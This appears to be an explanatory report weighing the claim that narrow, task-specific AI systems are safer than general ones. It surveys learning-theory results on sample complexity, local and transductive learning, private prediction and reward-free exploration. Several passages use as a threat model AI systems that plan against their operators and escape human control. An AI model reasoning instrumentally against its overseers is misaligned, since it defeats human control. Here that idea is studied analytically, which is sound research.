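# Are narrow, task-specific AI systems safer than general ones, and are they enough? The case from learning theory

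## What is the argument for narrow systems, and what does each step assume?

A narrow system is an AI system that people train and use for one task or a small fixed set of tasks, such as playing chess or flagging tumours in scans. A general system can do, or be directed to do, a wide range of distinct tasks. Familiar examples are chatbots and AI agents built on large language models. Narrow systems are common in medicine, banking and advertising, while the worry that an AI system might escape human control is mainly about general ones.

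Some researchers therefore ask whether society could get what it needs from narrow systems alone. Part of their case comes from learning theory, the mathematical study of how much data a machine needs to learn something. In some of its results, a specific question takes far less data to answer than a general one. It is easy, perhaps too easy, to conclude that many specialised systems that each need little data could replace the general ones, and that they would be safer because they would lack the broad knowledge needed to plan against the people who run them.

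### Learning from labelled examples

Suppose a packing plant wants a machine that sorts apples into "large" and "small" as the grower would. The grower weighs some apples and labels each one, and each weight with its label is a labelled example. Vapnik's *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory* (1999) describes such a problem in three parts: a source of inputs drawn at random from a fixed but unknown distribution, a supervisor who gives the output for each input, and a learning machine that can implement a set of functions. That set is the hypothesis class. Here it might hold 100 rules of the form "large if it weighs at least t grams", one for each of 100 whole-gram values of t. Learning means choosing the rule in the class with the lowest expected error on future apples.

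The number of apples the grower must label depends on how accurate the rule should be and how sure the plant wants to be of getting that accuracy. The share of future apples that the rule may get wrong is ε, and the probability that an unlucky sample leads to a worse rule is δ. The sample complexity is the number of examples needed to reach error ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

If the class is finite and contains the grower's own rule, a short calculation gives a number that is always enough. A rule with error above ε agrees with one random example with probability at most 1 − ε, so it agrees with m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). With |H| rules in the class, the chance that any bad one survives all m examples is at most |H|·e^(−εm). This falls to δ or below once

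m ≥ (1/ε) · (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)).

The formula calls for less data when there are fewer possible rules. For 100 rules, a 5% error and a 1% failure probability, 185 apples are enough. If the plant drops the assumption of a cut-off and allows every possible way of labelling 100 different weights, the class grows to 2^100 rules and the formula gives 1,479 apples.

### Vapnik's maxim

In *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory*, Vladimir Vapnik, one of the founders of the theory, advised readers with limited data to "try to avoid solving a more general problem as an intermediate step" (Vapnik, 2000; first published in 1995). He thought the principle was obvious but hard to follow.

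He was criticizing a habit of classical statistics. To tell two categories apart, the statistician Ronald Fisher and his successors first estimated the full probability distribution of each category, then derived a decision rule from the two estimates. A full distribution is a general-purpose tool because it can also be used to answer many other questions about the data. But it is hard to estimate accurately, because the estimation is in general an ill-posed problem, in which small errors in the data can produce large errors in the answer.

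In Vapnik's example, two groups each follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution over n measurements. The classical method requires two vectors of averages and two n × n covariance matrices (tables of how the measurements vary together), and it produces a curved boundary with n(n + 3)/2 coefficients. For 256 measurements, that is 33,152 coefficients, compared with about 256 for a flat boundary. Vapnik wrote that the curved boundary seldom succeeds in practice in high dimensions, and Fisher had recommended the flat one even when the curved one is correct in theory.

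Later in the same book, Vapnik separated categories in a 256-dimensional space with polynomials of up to degree seven. A general degree-seven polynomial in that space has about 16 trillion coefficients. He credited the success to finding the boundary directly, without estimating the distributions, so the lesson here is not about the number of coefficients.

Vapnik's maxim is advice for people who are short of data, and a company that trains on much of the public internet is not obviously in that position. His "specific" problem still involves finding a rule for every possible input. Transductive inference is narrower because it predicts labels only for a given set of points. Vapnik's aim in the passage was to learn from fewer observations, and he was not making a claim about safety.

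### Learning to act

Sorting apples is a series of unrelated judgements, but many tasks people want from AI involve actions that change what happens next. The standard way to describe such tasks is as a Markov decision process, which consists of a list of states, the actions available in each, the probabilities of moving between states, and a reward for each step.

Suppose a delivery cart has a battery that is either charged or low. Each delivery earns a reward of one point. Delivering on a charged battery leaves it charged with probability 0.8 and low with probability 0.2. Delivering on a low battery still earns the point but strands the cart for good. Recharging restores the battery but earns nothing. A policy is a rule that maps what the agent has observed to its next action, such as "deliver when charged, recharge when low".

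That policy earns an average of five points every six steps, indefinitely. "Always deliver" earns six points on average and then nothing more. A myopic agent, one that pursues only the immediate result of its next action, would always deliver, because at each step a delivery earns more points than a recharge. Choosing the charger for the sake of later deliveries is a very harmless form of instrumental reasoning.

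### The five claims

The argument for relying on narrow systems breaks into five claims, and one can accept any of them and reject the next.

1. Answering specific queries can take less data than learning a general function.
2. Narrow systems can therefore reach the competence that their tasks demand.
3. That competence does not require a general world model, meaning information sufficient to predict how the world at large changes under different actions.
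4. Without such a model, dangerous instrumental reasoning is absent or weak.
5. A set of such systems can meet society's needs.

A query is one specific question put to a learner. In *Active Local Learning*, Backurs, Blum and Gupta (2020) gave the example of a hospital that wants to predict how a treatment would turn out for one patient. Past outcomes are sensitive, so the hospital wants to look up as few as possible. For one family of functions, they proved that the number of outcomes needed to answer such a query does not grow with the complexity of the family, whereas the usual way of learning the whole function needs more outcomes as complexity rises. This solidly supports the word "can" in claim 1. However, the result assumes a large pool of records without outcomes, and that pool must grow with the complexity of the family.

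The "therefore" in claim 2 is too strong, because answering one query with few resources does not show competence at a job that consists of thousands of different ones. Advocates of narrow systems mostly rely on the track record instead. Anthony Aguirre argued in the 2025 essay *Keep The Future Human* that for nearly any discrete, well-defined task, developers can probably construct a score and train a narrow system to beat people at it. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) added in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that energy spent on a finite set of tasks should yield more performance than the same energy spread over an unlimited number. Their favourite example is chess, where it is not particularly difficult to write a program much stronger than Magnus Carlsen.

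Both arguments assume a task that somebody can define the limits of and score. The resource argument also assumes that tasks compete for capacity, but learning one task sometimes helps with another. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) wanted strong narrow systems partly for safety, but began by observing that the most competent systems in any particular domain were general ones.

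One can favour specialised systems without accepting claim 3. Goldfeder and colleagues argue against generality, but in the same paper they recommend world models for planning and for handling new tasks without practice. Much depends on what "general" means here. To plan well, the cart's controller needs a model of the transition probabilities for two states, and that model is no cause for concern. It is an open question how much a model must cover beyond a task for the system to do that task well.

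Michaud and colleagues supported claim 4 by arguing that operating autonomously in the world takes a wide range of skills, so an ecosystem of narrow tools may reduce the risk of losing control. They described this argument as more speculative than their other points. As the cart example shows, instrumental reasoning itself takes hardly any knowledge. The argument must therefore assume that dangerous forms of instrumental reasoning require knowledge of operators, computers and institutions, and that narrow systems lack this knowledge. Even then, "safe" would refer only to the risk of losing control. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, lists biased hiring decisions, car crashes and harmful medical recommendations among the harms that narrow systems can cause.

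A second argument for the safety of narrow systems does not depend on world models. According to *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper about policing, the safety of narrow AI comes in significant part from how people build it, with bounded tasks, defined data and measurable outputs. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) made a similar point about testing in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. Evaluators of a task-specific system know what to measure, can fix the range of inputs in advance, and can reproduce one another's results. On this view, a narrow system is safer because people can check it, whatever it has learned. Much of the safety case would therefore hold even if claims 3 and 4 were both false.

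The most elaborate defence of claim 5 is Eric Drexler's 2019 proposal for comprehensive AI services, which the Future of Humanity Institute published. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* makes a more modest case. It recommends using a narrow tool wherever a viable one exists, but warns that in many cases none will, because the training data may be unavailable, the task too novel or the development too costly.

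### Five senses of "narrow"

All five claims use or rely on the word "narrow", but not all in the same sense. A system can be narrow in its task, its training data, its knowledge, the actions people permit it to take, or its planning horizon, which is how far ahead it takes consequences into account when making choices. Ordinary systems can be narrow in some of these ways and not in others.

| | Protein-structure predictor | Chess engine | Coding assistant |
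|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Many tasks within one science | One game | One trade, many distinct jobs |
| Training data | Molecular sequences and structures | Chess positions, or none | Code and a great deal of other text |
| Knowledge | Molecules | Rules and the worth of positions | Very broad |
| Permitted actions | Return a structure | Return a legal move | From suggesting a line to running commands |
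| Planning horizon | None | Many moves | From one line to a long project |

A chess engine is about as narrow as software gets, except in how far ahead it plans. It searches through moves and replies and will give up a piece now for a win much later, so a system can plan far ahead without any knowledge of the world beyond the board. A coding assistant that only proposes the next line has a short horizon and a small range of actions, but its underlying model, as Michaud and colleagues pointed out, is likely to hold information on Roman history, home cooking and medical diagnosis. Giving that model permission to run commands widens its range of actions with no further training.

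The label "narrow" can mislead in other ways. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda by an international group of scientists, excludes self-driving cars from its scope as narrow systems. Their task is narrow, but they move heavy machinery through public streets. Whether AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, is narrow depends on which part of it one is classifying. The trained chess player is narrow, but the learning algorithm behind it also mastered shogi, and Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI* places that algorithm somewhere between narrow and general.

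The savings in learning theory come from narrowing the task or the question. Claim 4 requires narrow knowledge, and restricted actions and a short horizon support it further. A developer can narrow the task or the question without narrowing the system's knowledge, actions, or horizon.

Official definitions distinguish narrow from general AI mostly by task. The *International AI Safety Report* defines a model as general-purpose if it can perform, or be adapted to perform, a wide variety of tasks, even if it is later adapted to a smaller set. The tasks can all belong to a single domain, such as structural biology, if they are wide-ranging and sufficiently distinct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) therefore lists AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins and other biological molecules, as general-purpose, alongside the coding agent Claude Code. Its reason is that models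 trained to predict protein structure are also useful for predicting interactions between proteins, finding binding sites for small molecules and designing cyclic peptides.

Wang and colleagues instead classify systems by how they are trained. Task-specific systems learn almost exclusively from labelled examples of the task, whereas general-purpose ones learn by filling in missing parts of their training data. A predictor trained on experimentally determined structures looks task-specific by that test, so the two definitions can classify the same system differently. Under both definitions, a general model fine-tuned for one job is still a general model.

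The *International AI Safety Report* defines narrow AI as AI trained for a specific task that captures "a correspondingly very limited body of knowledge". The word "correspondingly" assumes that a system built for a small task has only a small body of knowledge. This is true of a chess engine but not of a coding assistant made from a large language model, which is the kind of specialised system developers now most often build.

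## When is answering one query easier than learning the whole function?

The argument's first claim is that answering specific queries can take less data than learning a general function. This is true in some settings, but false in perhaps the most ordinary kind of machine learning, in which a system learns a yes-or-no rule from randomly chosen labelled examples. Much depends on whether the learner can choose its data after the question arrives. It also depends on the goal, because in some of the results below answering a single query needs fewer labels, while in others it takes less computing time or protects privacy.

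### Buying labels near the question

Backurs and colleagues illustrated the problem with a hospital. In the simplest version, each patient is represented by a number x between 0 and 1, such as a rescaled blood measurement, and each outcome is also a number between 0 and 1. The hospital has plenty of measurements, but each outcome, or label, has a cost.

The hypothesis class contains every L-Lipschitz function, meaning every function whose slope never exceeds L. If L is 1, the predicted outcome can climb from 0 to 1 only over the full range of measurements. If L is 1,000,000, it can do so within a millionth of the range, so one patient's outcome is informative only about patients with almost identical measurements. The class becomes more complex as L grows, and standard training needs about L/ε³ labels to get within ε of the lowest average error possible in the class. It needs that many even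 when the hospital wants a prediction for only one patient.

The local method first prepares without using any labels. It cuts the range into alternating long intervals of length 1/(Lε) and short intervals of length 1/L, starting from a random offset. It also draws a large pool of unlabelled records. It uses the same intervals and pool for every query.

When a query x falls in a long interval, the algorithm looks up the labels of the pool's records in that interval, finds the L-Lipschitz function that fits them best, and returns that function's value at x. If x falls in a short interval, the algorithm fits a function in the same way to the long interval on each side, connects the two functions with a straight line, and returns the line's value at x.

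The algorithm fits each long interval separately, so the functions on either side of a short interval may have very different values where they meet it. A straight line across the short interval connects them. All values lie between 0 and 1 and each short interval is 1/L wide, so the line is never steeper than L. Every answer the algorithm could give therefore lies on one L-Lipschitz function, although the algorithm never computes all of it. The lines reduce accuracy somewhat because they don't use the records in the short intervals. But these intervals cover only about a fraction ε of the range, and the random offset makes it unlikely that many patients fall inside them.

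Backurs and colleagues require the answers to all possible queries, taken together, to form one near-optimal function because they measure success by the average error over all patients. One patient has no weight in that average, so an algorithm could otherwise return nonsense for a single query and still count as nearly optimal. Even with this requirement, the guarantee doesn't limit the error for the particular patient in the clinic. It also holds only with probability greater than one half, over the random choices made in preparation.

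Each answer takes about (1/ε⁴)·log(1/ε) labels. This number does not depend on L, because a steeper class makes the intervals narrower but does not change how many records the algorithm needs inside each one. For ε = 0.1, ignoring constant factors, the label counts are as follows.

| | L = 10 | L = 1,000 | L = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels for one local answer | 23,000 | 23,000 | 23,000 |
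| Labels for standard training | 10,000 | 1 million | 1 billion |
| Unlabelled records in the pool | 230,000 | 23 million | 23 billion |

At L = 10 the local method saves nothing, because a long interval then has length 1, which is the entire range. At L = 1,000,000 the saving in labels is enormous, but the pool would have to hold more records than there are people alive. The middle column looks more practical for a real institution.

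The saving in labels also shrinks as queries accumulate. At L = 1,000,000, answering about 43,000 queries in different intervals takes as many labels as standard training. A second query in the same interval can reuse the labels of the first, and there are about 91,000 long intervals, so the total levels off at around two billion labels. A hospital that keeps asking about new kinds of patient will end up using roughly twice as many labels as it would need to learn the whole function.

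The hospital can also use the method to estimate how well the best function in the class would do before learning that function, which may matter more in practice. To do this, it runs the method on a random sample of about 1/ε² patients with known outcomes. The estimate needs about (1/ε⁶)·log(1/ε) labels, or 2.3 million at ε = 0.1, whatever the value of L.

### Answering from stored examples

In logic, starting with the query mainly saves computing time. In "Reasoning with Models" (1994), Khardon and Roth proposed storing knowledge as a set of examples that satisfy a formula, instead of the formula itself. They developed the idea in "Learning to Reason" (1997), which gave this line of research its name.

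Suppose a car maker's order form accepts some combinations of options and rejects others, and an unknown formula describes the ones it accepts. The formula is in disjunctive normal form (DNF), which means it is a list of alternatives, such as "diesel and manual, or electric and automatic, or petrol and tow bar". A query is a statement to check, such as "every car with a tow bar has the larger radiator". The obvious plan is to learn the formula from past orders and then deduce whether the statement follows from it.

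Both steps of that plan are difficult. Juba (2012), in *Learning implicitly in reasoning in PAC-Semantics*, called learning DNF formulas from examples the central open problem of computational learning theory. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", the usual name for guarantees with an ε and a δ.) The deduction step is NP-hard for the queries that Khardon and Roth considered, so nobody knows an efficient method that always works. Yet Khardon and Roth showed that an efficient system can do the two steps together. The simplest illustration is a system that keeps the past orders and counts how many of them satisfy the query. It applies Vapnik's maxim to logic by skipping the difficult step of turning the examples into a formula, since the examples already contain the information needed for the answer.

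The answer is weaker than a logical proof because it certifies only that a rule holds in at least a fraction 1 − ε of cases drawn from the same source as the examples. The apple formula, applied to a hypothesis class of one rule, gives the number of examples needed to check that rule. We can accept the rule if it passes on all of m ≥ (1/ε)·ln(1/δ) examples, which is about 300 when ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. *Query-Driven Learning for Lifted Reasoning* (Ge and Juba, 2026) uses this check as its baseline for examples with nothing missing.

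If the learner had to find the right rule among a million candidates, the same formula would give 1,681 examples, less than six times as many, because the number of examples grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. The check also assumes that somebody has already thought of the rule. So in this setting, asking a single question saves a modest amount of data.

In *Query-driven PAC-Learning for Reasoning*, Juba (2019) drew a similar conclusion about large collections of rules, or knowledge bases. Leslie Valiant, who founded this branch of learning theory, had shown in 2006 that a reasonable amount of data is enough to learn a large knowledge base. But a computer could still struggle to represent and search it.

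### Records with gaps

Counting satisfied examples works only if the records are complete. Juba's 2012 paper dealt with incomplete records by combining them with background knowledge. In its example, we know that the birds in an aviary fly unless they are penguins, and that penguins eat fish. At feeding time we notice that most of the birds seem not to eat fish. It follows that most of them can fly, although we never saw one fly and did not know beforehand how many were penguins.

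For each example, the algorithm fills in the facts the example shows, simplifies the query and the background knowledge accordingly, and runs a theorem prover that searches only for proofs of a limited kind. It rejects the query if the prover fails on more than a fraction ε of the examples, and otherwise accepts it.

This takes about (1/(2γ²))·ln(1/δ) examples, where γ is a margin that separates the queries it must accept from those it must reject. For γ = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, that is about 600 examples. The number does not depend on how many facts there are to describe or how complicated the unstated rules behind the answer are. But a proof of the permitted kind must exist, and enough of the records must show its missing premises to be true.

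Because the algorithm never has to produce a rule, it can use rules with exceptions, such as "things stay where they are unless someone moves them". Learning such rules explicitly is hard. Juba pointed out that an efficient method for learning even simple "and" rules with exceptions would also solve the DNF problem.

With the earlier method, nobody can see what the system has learned. Juba's 2019 paper called this a drawback, because the method leaves only a set of proofs about individual examples, which may not be interpretable enough for human oversight. The newer algorithm works backwards from the query through a series of subgoals, and adopts as a rule any subgoal it reaches that no example contradicts. It returns a proof together with these rules, which a person can read.

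Juba suggested using the algorithm to detect fraud. A bank could supply a definition of legitimate behaviour and a set of transactions it knows to be legitimate, and the algorithm would look for observable properties that guarantee legitimacy. The bank could then inspect any new transaction that lacked them.

Giving readable reasons for answers requires more data. The 2019 method needs on the order of (1/(εη))·(B + log(1/δ)) examples, where B is the length in bits of the longest proof it may return, and η, explained below, measures how much the records reveal. The 2012 bound had no term for proof length. This difference matters to anyone who hopes that query-by-query systems will be easier to oversee, because the version with the smaller bound gives the overseer less to inspect.

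Ge and Juba extended the approach to rules about every object of a kind, such as "every squirrel is grey". Each example is now a scene that may contain any number of squirrels, and the record shows only a few of them. If the record-keepers never write down the colour of a red squirrel, the rule will look perfect however many red squirrels there are. Ge and Juba proved that in such a case, a world where the rule always holds and one where it often fails can produce identical records, so no algorithm can tell them apart, even with more data of the same kind.

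They therefore assume bounded concealment, which means that whenever a rule is false in a scene, the record shows a counterexample with probability at least η. A rule that fails in more than a share ε of scenes is then visibly false in at least a share ηε of the records, so the check needs 300/η examples instead of 300. In one of Juba's examples from 2019, a separate coin toss decides whether the record includes each fact. A counterexample that involves five facts is then fully visible only one time in 32, so the check needs about 9,600 examples.

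Random gaps in the data are easier to handle than gaps that depend on the missing values. In another of Juba's examples, people with unusually high or low incomes are less willing to answer a survey. The missing answers are then the ones most likely to contradict a rule about incomes, so η may be tiny. Ge and Juba also proved a lower bound that grows in proportion to 1/(ηε), so no algorithm can avoid this growth as η shrinks.

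When the algorithm has to find supporting rules as well as check one, Ge and Juba's bound is on the order of

(N^(s−1) · log N + log(1/δ)) / (ηε).

N is the number of distinct basic statements in the background knowledge. The number s limits the complexity of the proof, and is the number of intermediate statements that someone checking the proof must hold in memory at once. In the paper's example, the background knowledge includes the facts that squirrels live in trees and eat nuts. Some nut-eaters in the scenes are not grey, but every tree-dweller is. The algorithm finds that no scene contradicts "tree-dwellers are grey" and combines this with "squirrels live in trees" to prove that squirrels are grey.

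With 20 basic statements, complete records, and the same ε and δ as before, the formula gives about 6,300 examples for s = 2 and about 120,000 for s = 3, ignoring constants. The number of examples needed now depends heavily on how complicated the argument for this one answer is, so a query with a simple justification can need few examples even in a domain that is infeasible to learn completely. The algorithm also discards a rule after one counterexample, so it is guaranteed to find a proof only when rules without exceptions are enough. Ge and Juba left the question of noisy data open.

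### Answering without releasing the model

When privacy is required, answering queries can be possible even where learning a rule is impossible. A learning method is differentially private if its output hardly depends on any one person's record, so that nobody can work backwards from the output to the person. The requirement applies to whatever is released, which for a hospital could be a model or only the model's answers.

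The difference exists even for the grower's cut-off rules, which the privacy literature calls threshold functions. These are about the easiest rules to learn without privacy, but learning them privately takes a number of examples that grows with the number of possible weights, so it is impossible if there are infinitely many. *Private Everlasting Prediction* (2023), by Naor and colleagues, presents a predictor that keeps its rule hidden and answers an endless stream of queries. For thresholds, this predictor needs only a constant number of initial examples, even with infinitely many possible weights. A plausible intuition is that a published cut-off is an exact number that depends on the few apples nearest to it, so it reveals much more than the answer "large" does.

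Dwork and Feldman considered a single query in 2018. Answering a stream of queries is harder because a predictor that always used the same hidden rule would slowly reveal it through its answers. *Private Everlasting Prediction* points out that the predictor must keep changing its rule, using the incoming queries to do so. The people who ask the questions therefore need privacy protection too, and the paper's construction provides it.

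Real scales have finitely many readings, so the outright impossibility is a limiting case. The accuracy guarantee holds only if the queries come from the same distribution as the training examples, a condition that *Private Truly-Everlasting Robust-Prediction* (2024) restates in its definitions. The system also contains at least as much knowledge as one with a published model, because the operator still holds a rule that covers every possible query, even though the public does not see it.

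### When the labels come first

The hospital could decide which labels to buy after it knew which patient it was asking about. Usually, a developer has a fixed set of labelled examples before any query arrives. In that case, for ordinary yes-or-no classification, transductive inference, which predicts labels only for a given set of points, is hardly easier than finding a rule for all points.

Suppose the grower has labelled 99 of 100 apples, all of different weights, and the plant wants to know only the label of the unlabelled apple, which was picked at random. Apples lighter than some cut-off are small and heavier ones are large. The other 99 labels usually determine the answer, since an apple lighter than a small one must also be small. The answer is uncertain only when the unlabelled apple's weight is between those of the heaviest known small apple and the lightest known large one. If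 the plant always guesses "small" then, it is wrong only when the unlabelled apple is the lightest of the large ones. At most one of the 100 apples fits that description, so the probability of a mistake is at most 1%.

Dughmi (2025), in *PAC Learning is just Bipartite Matching (Sort of)*, explains how to treat any class of rules in this way. In a one-inclusion graph, each point is a possible labelling of the batch, and a line connects two points if their labellings differ on a single item. Each line represents a case where the known labels do not settle the missing one, so the learner must choose one end as its guess. The guess is wrong if the true labelling is at the other end. The learner's worst-case error is the largest number of wrong guesses it makes for any single true labelling, divided by the number of items. For the apples, the graph is a chain of 101 points, and choosing the "small"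 end of every line leaves each labelling with at most one mistake.

How well this works in general depends on the class's VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For cut-offs, d is 1, because no cut-off can make the lighter of two apples large and the heavier one small. In 1994, Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth used the one-inclusion graph to show that a learner can always keep its chance of getting the missing label wrong to at most d/n, where n is the number of items.

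A learner of a general rule does about as well as one that only has to label a test set it can see in advance (transductive learning), provided some rule in the class fits every label. *Even Sharper Bounds for Transductive Learning and Its Applications* (Yang, 2026) reports that the best achievable error for a general rule is of order d/m, where d is the VC dimension of the class and m is the number of labelled examples, and that the lower limit on error for transductive learning is of the same order. *Minimax Lower Bounds for Realizable Transductive Classification* (Tolstikhin, 2016) shows that a transductive learner needs at least on the order of d/ε labelled examples to reach error ε.

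Dughmi notes that the two kinds of inference are essentially equivalent for one test point, as long as the rule may take any form. Any procedure that labels one new apple using the labelled examples can be run on every possible apple with the same examples, so it already defines a general rule.

The same reasoning applies to the hospital's algorithm, which also defines a whole function. But running it on every patient would require labels for every interval. The algorithm saves labels by choosing which ones to get based on the question, which a learner with a fixed set of labelled examples can't do.

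One can convert either type of learner into the other. Running a single-answer learner several times on fresh random samples, then using a few spare examples to pick the best resulting rule, gives a general learner. In the other direction, a general learner can answer a single query by training on random draws from the labelled part of the batch and applying its rule to the unlabelled item. Each conversion raises the error by at most a constant factor, plus a small allowance for unlucky samples. Dughmi, Kalayci and York (2024), in *Is Transductive Learning Equivalent to PAC Learning?*, found that the two kinds of learning are essentially equivalent under most natural measures of error when some rule in the class fits all the labels. For yes-or-no classification, they found that the equivalence holds even when no rule fits perfectly.

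When there are more than two labels and no perfect rule, it is less clear whether answering one query is easier. Dughmi could not rule out that filling in one missing label takes more examples than learning a general rule, by a factor of about 1/ε. This possibility arises because the transductive guarantee must hold for every fixed batch, including one an adversary chose, while the general guarantee averages over random samples. *Two Dimensions Govern Agnostic Multiclass Transductive Learning* (2026) gives a new upper bound for this case, but no conversion that works for every bounded measure of error.

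Thinking about one query at a time helps in another way when there are many labels. The standard method, which picks the rule in the class that best fits the data, can then fail completely on problems that other methods can learn, and so can any other method that must choose its final rule from the class. According to Dughmi, all the known general-purpose learners for such problems rely on transductive learners, which can give answers that no single rule in the class would give. However, the graphs they use can be too large to be practical. Even with only two labels, 100 items and d = 10, a graph can have about 19 trillion points.

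### A system that answers millions of queries

A deployed system may answer millions of queries, and the number of labels the hospital's method needs depends on where those queries fall. If they are scattered across the whole range, then at L = 1,000,000 the hospital soon needs more labels than standard training would have. If they all fall within 1% of the range, then however many arrive, the hospital needs labels for only about 900 long intervals. That is 21 million labels, about 2% of what standard training needs.

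For a heavily used system, nearly all the benefit comes from narrowing the range of questions, and ordinary training can capture it without a query-by-query method. Suppose a function has a maximum slope of 1,000,000. Stretching 1% of its input range to full width reduces the maximum slope to 10,000. Standard training on that 1% alone would take about ten million labels, half as many as the local method. This favors narrow systems more than the result about single queries does, since people use a narrow system many times for a limited task.

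Rule checking scales differently because one set of examples can serve many queries. To check a million fixed rules and keep the chance of wrongly accepting even one bad rule to 5%, a system must limit the chance for each rule to one in 20 million. The formula then gives 1,681 examples, the same number as for choosing among a million candidates. This calculation holds only if people fix the rules before they look at the examples. If users choose new rules based on earlier answers, they can unintentionally pick a rule that fits the stored examples but fails elsewhere.

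Errors also add up when a system builds on its own answers. If a conclusion depends on 20 learned rules, each of which holds in 99% of cases, the conclusion is only guaranteed to hold in 80% of cases. Juba showed that we can't improve this guarantee in general without knowing more about where the cases come from. Collections of narrow systems that use one another's outputs have the same problem, even when each system performs as its developer promised.

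The safety argument depends on a system lacking knowledge outside its task, and answering queries one at a time doesn't ensure that. Juba's 2012 algorithm never writes down a rule, but it can use its stored records to answer any question that has a short enough proof, on any subject the records cover. A hospital that wanted a system to know about only one treatment would have to limit the records it stored, because accepting only one question at a time would not limit what the system knows.

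## How much cheaper is it to learn one task than to prepare for any task?

Reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards, is a good place to test whether narrow systems need less data, because an agent's actions affect what data it sees. In the standard setting, preparing for every possible task in an environment takes S times as much data as learning one task, where S is the number of states. However, preparing for a long but finite list of tasks avoids most of that increase, so the result supports narrow systems less strongly than the factor of S suggests.

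### Three problems for one cart

Suppose the delivery cart now works in a large building. It has A actions and S states, each state a combination of position, battery level and load. An episode lasts H steps, called the horizon, and then the cart returns to the entrance. Each step earns between 0 and 1 points, so an episode earns at most H. The cart starts with no information about where its actions lead. Sample complexity here is the number of episodes it needs to produce a policy within ε points of the best one.

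The easiest problem has one reward, which is known in advance. The company first decides that the cart will carry post to the offices, and the cart then explores to learn that task.

In reward-agnostic exploration, the company has a fixed list of N tasks, but the cart explores without earning any rewards. It must then produce a good policy for each task.

Reward-free exploration does not use a list. The cart explores without rewards, and then someone may reveal any reward, including one designed to exploit the gaps in its records. The cart must plan from those records without making another trip. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues introduced this problem in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) because developers often adjust a reward by trial and error until the agent behaves as they want, and exploring again after every adjustment wastes data.

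### Why an unknown reward costs more

Suppose one button sends the cart to any of 10,000 rooms with equal probability, and the cart has pressed it 100 times. If the reward is known, the cart needs to estimate only the average payoff from pressing the button. When payoffs are between 0 and 1, 100 tries are enough to estimate that average to within about 0.1.

If someone chooses the reward later, they can offer one point for each room the cart happened to visit and nothing for the others. The button always earns a point according to the cart's records, so the cart will choose it over another button that reliably earns half a point, even though the first button earns at most 0.01 points on average. To be safe against every such reward, the cart must know all 10,000 probabilities well enough that its estimate of the total probability of any set of rooms is off by at most ε. This takes on the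 order of 10,000 times as many tries.

The same applies throughout the building, where there are SA combinations of a state and an action, and each may lead to any of S states. For each combination, the cart needs an average if it has one known reward, but a whole distribution if it must prepare for any reward. A known reward also lets the cart neglect some places. Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022) write in *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* that an agent with a known reward need not learn every transition equally precisely and can focus on those that lead to high reward.

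Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration*, proved a guarantee for any reward that makes the extra cost easy to see. Their algorithm needs on the order of

(H⁴SA/ε²) · (S + log(1/δ))

episodes. In the formula for the apples, the last factor was ln |H| + ln(1/δ), where |H| was the number of rules that might be correct. Here S takes the place of ln |H|, because the number of rewards that someone could reveal is effectively exponential in S.

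The agent does not have to study places it can hardly ever reach, because they contribute almost nothing to the value of any policy. Jin and colleagues call a state significant at a given step if some policy reaches it at that step with probability greater than ε/(2SH²). For a building with 100,000 states, H = 20 and ε = 0.1, the cart may ignore a place if even the best route reaches it less than about once in 800 million episodes.

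Their algorithm must learn to reach all the other states. For each state and step, it defines a reward that is given only for being in that state at that step, and uses a standard method to find policies that obtain it. It then runs policies chosen at random from this set, records which state follows each action, and estimates the transition probabilities from the counts. Once the real reward is specified, the algorithm plans as if these estimates were exact.

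### The size of the gap

Learning a task with one known reward takes about H³SA/ε² episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Zhang, Chen and Lee (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, proved that an algorithm can achieve this for every ε. Earlier guarantees matched the formula only for very large samples. The survey *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors.

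The number needed to prepare for any reward is on the order of H³S²A/ε². Jin and colleagues proved in 2020 that no algorithm can avoid the S², but their upper and lower limits differed by a factor of H³. Later algorithms lowered the upper limit to H³S²A/ε², and *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) then raised the lower limit to match.

The lower limit comes from an environment like a building with n halls, each at the end of a known route. Every action in a hall leads to one of 2n rooms, with almost equal probability. A later reward can require the agent to go to any one hall and make the best action there depend on the slight differences in probability. An agent that knew the reward could study only that hall, but without it the agent must study every hall in advance, which takes on the order of nA/ε² episodes per hall. Because n is a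 fixed fraction of S, the total grows with S².

Ridel and Cohen added two features to this environment. The agent can wait at the entrance, and the probabilities in each hall change from one step to the next. A later reward can require the agent to leave at a particular time, so the agent must learn each hall separately for each possible departure time, which adds the missing factor of H.

For S = 100,000, A = 10, H = 20 and ε = 0.1, the formulas give about 8×10¹¹ episodes for one reward and 8×10¹⁶ for any reward. If an episode took one second, the cart would need about 25,000 years to learn its task and 2.5 billion years to prepare for any task. These numbers are so large partly because 0.1 points out of a possible 20 is a strict standard. The example is also near the limit of where the theory applies, because Jin and colleagues' lower limit holds only if H is at least some constant times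 log₂ S, and log₂ S is about 17 here.

Long horizons matter much less than the number of states. Zhang, Du and Ji (2020), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning*, studied environments whose transition probabilities stay the same at every step, and measured error as a share of the total reward. Their algorithm needs on the order of S²A/ε² episodes, which still grows with the square of the number of states, S, but depends on the horizon only through logarithms.

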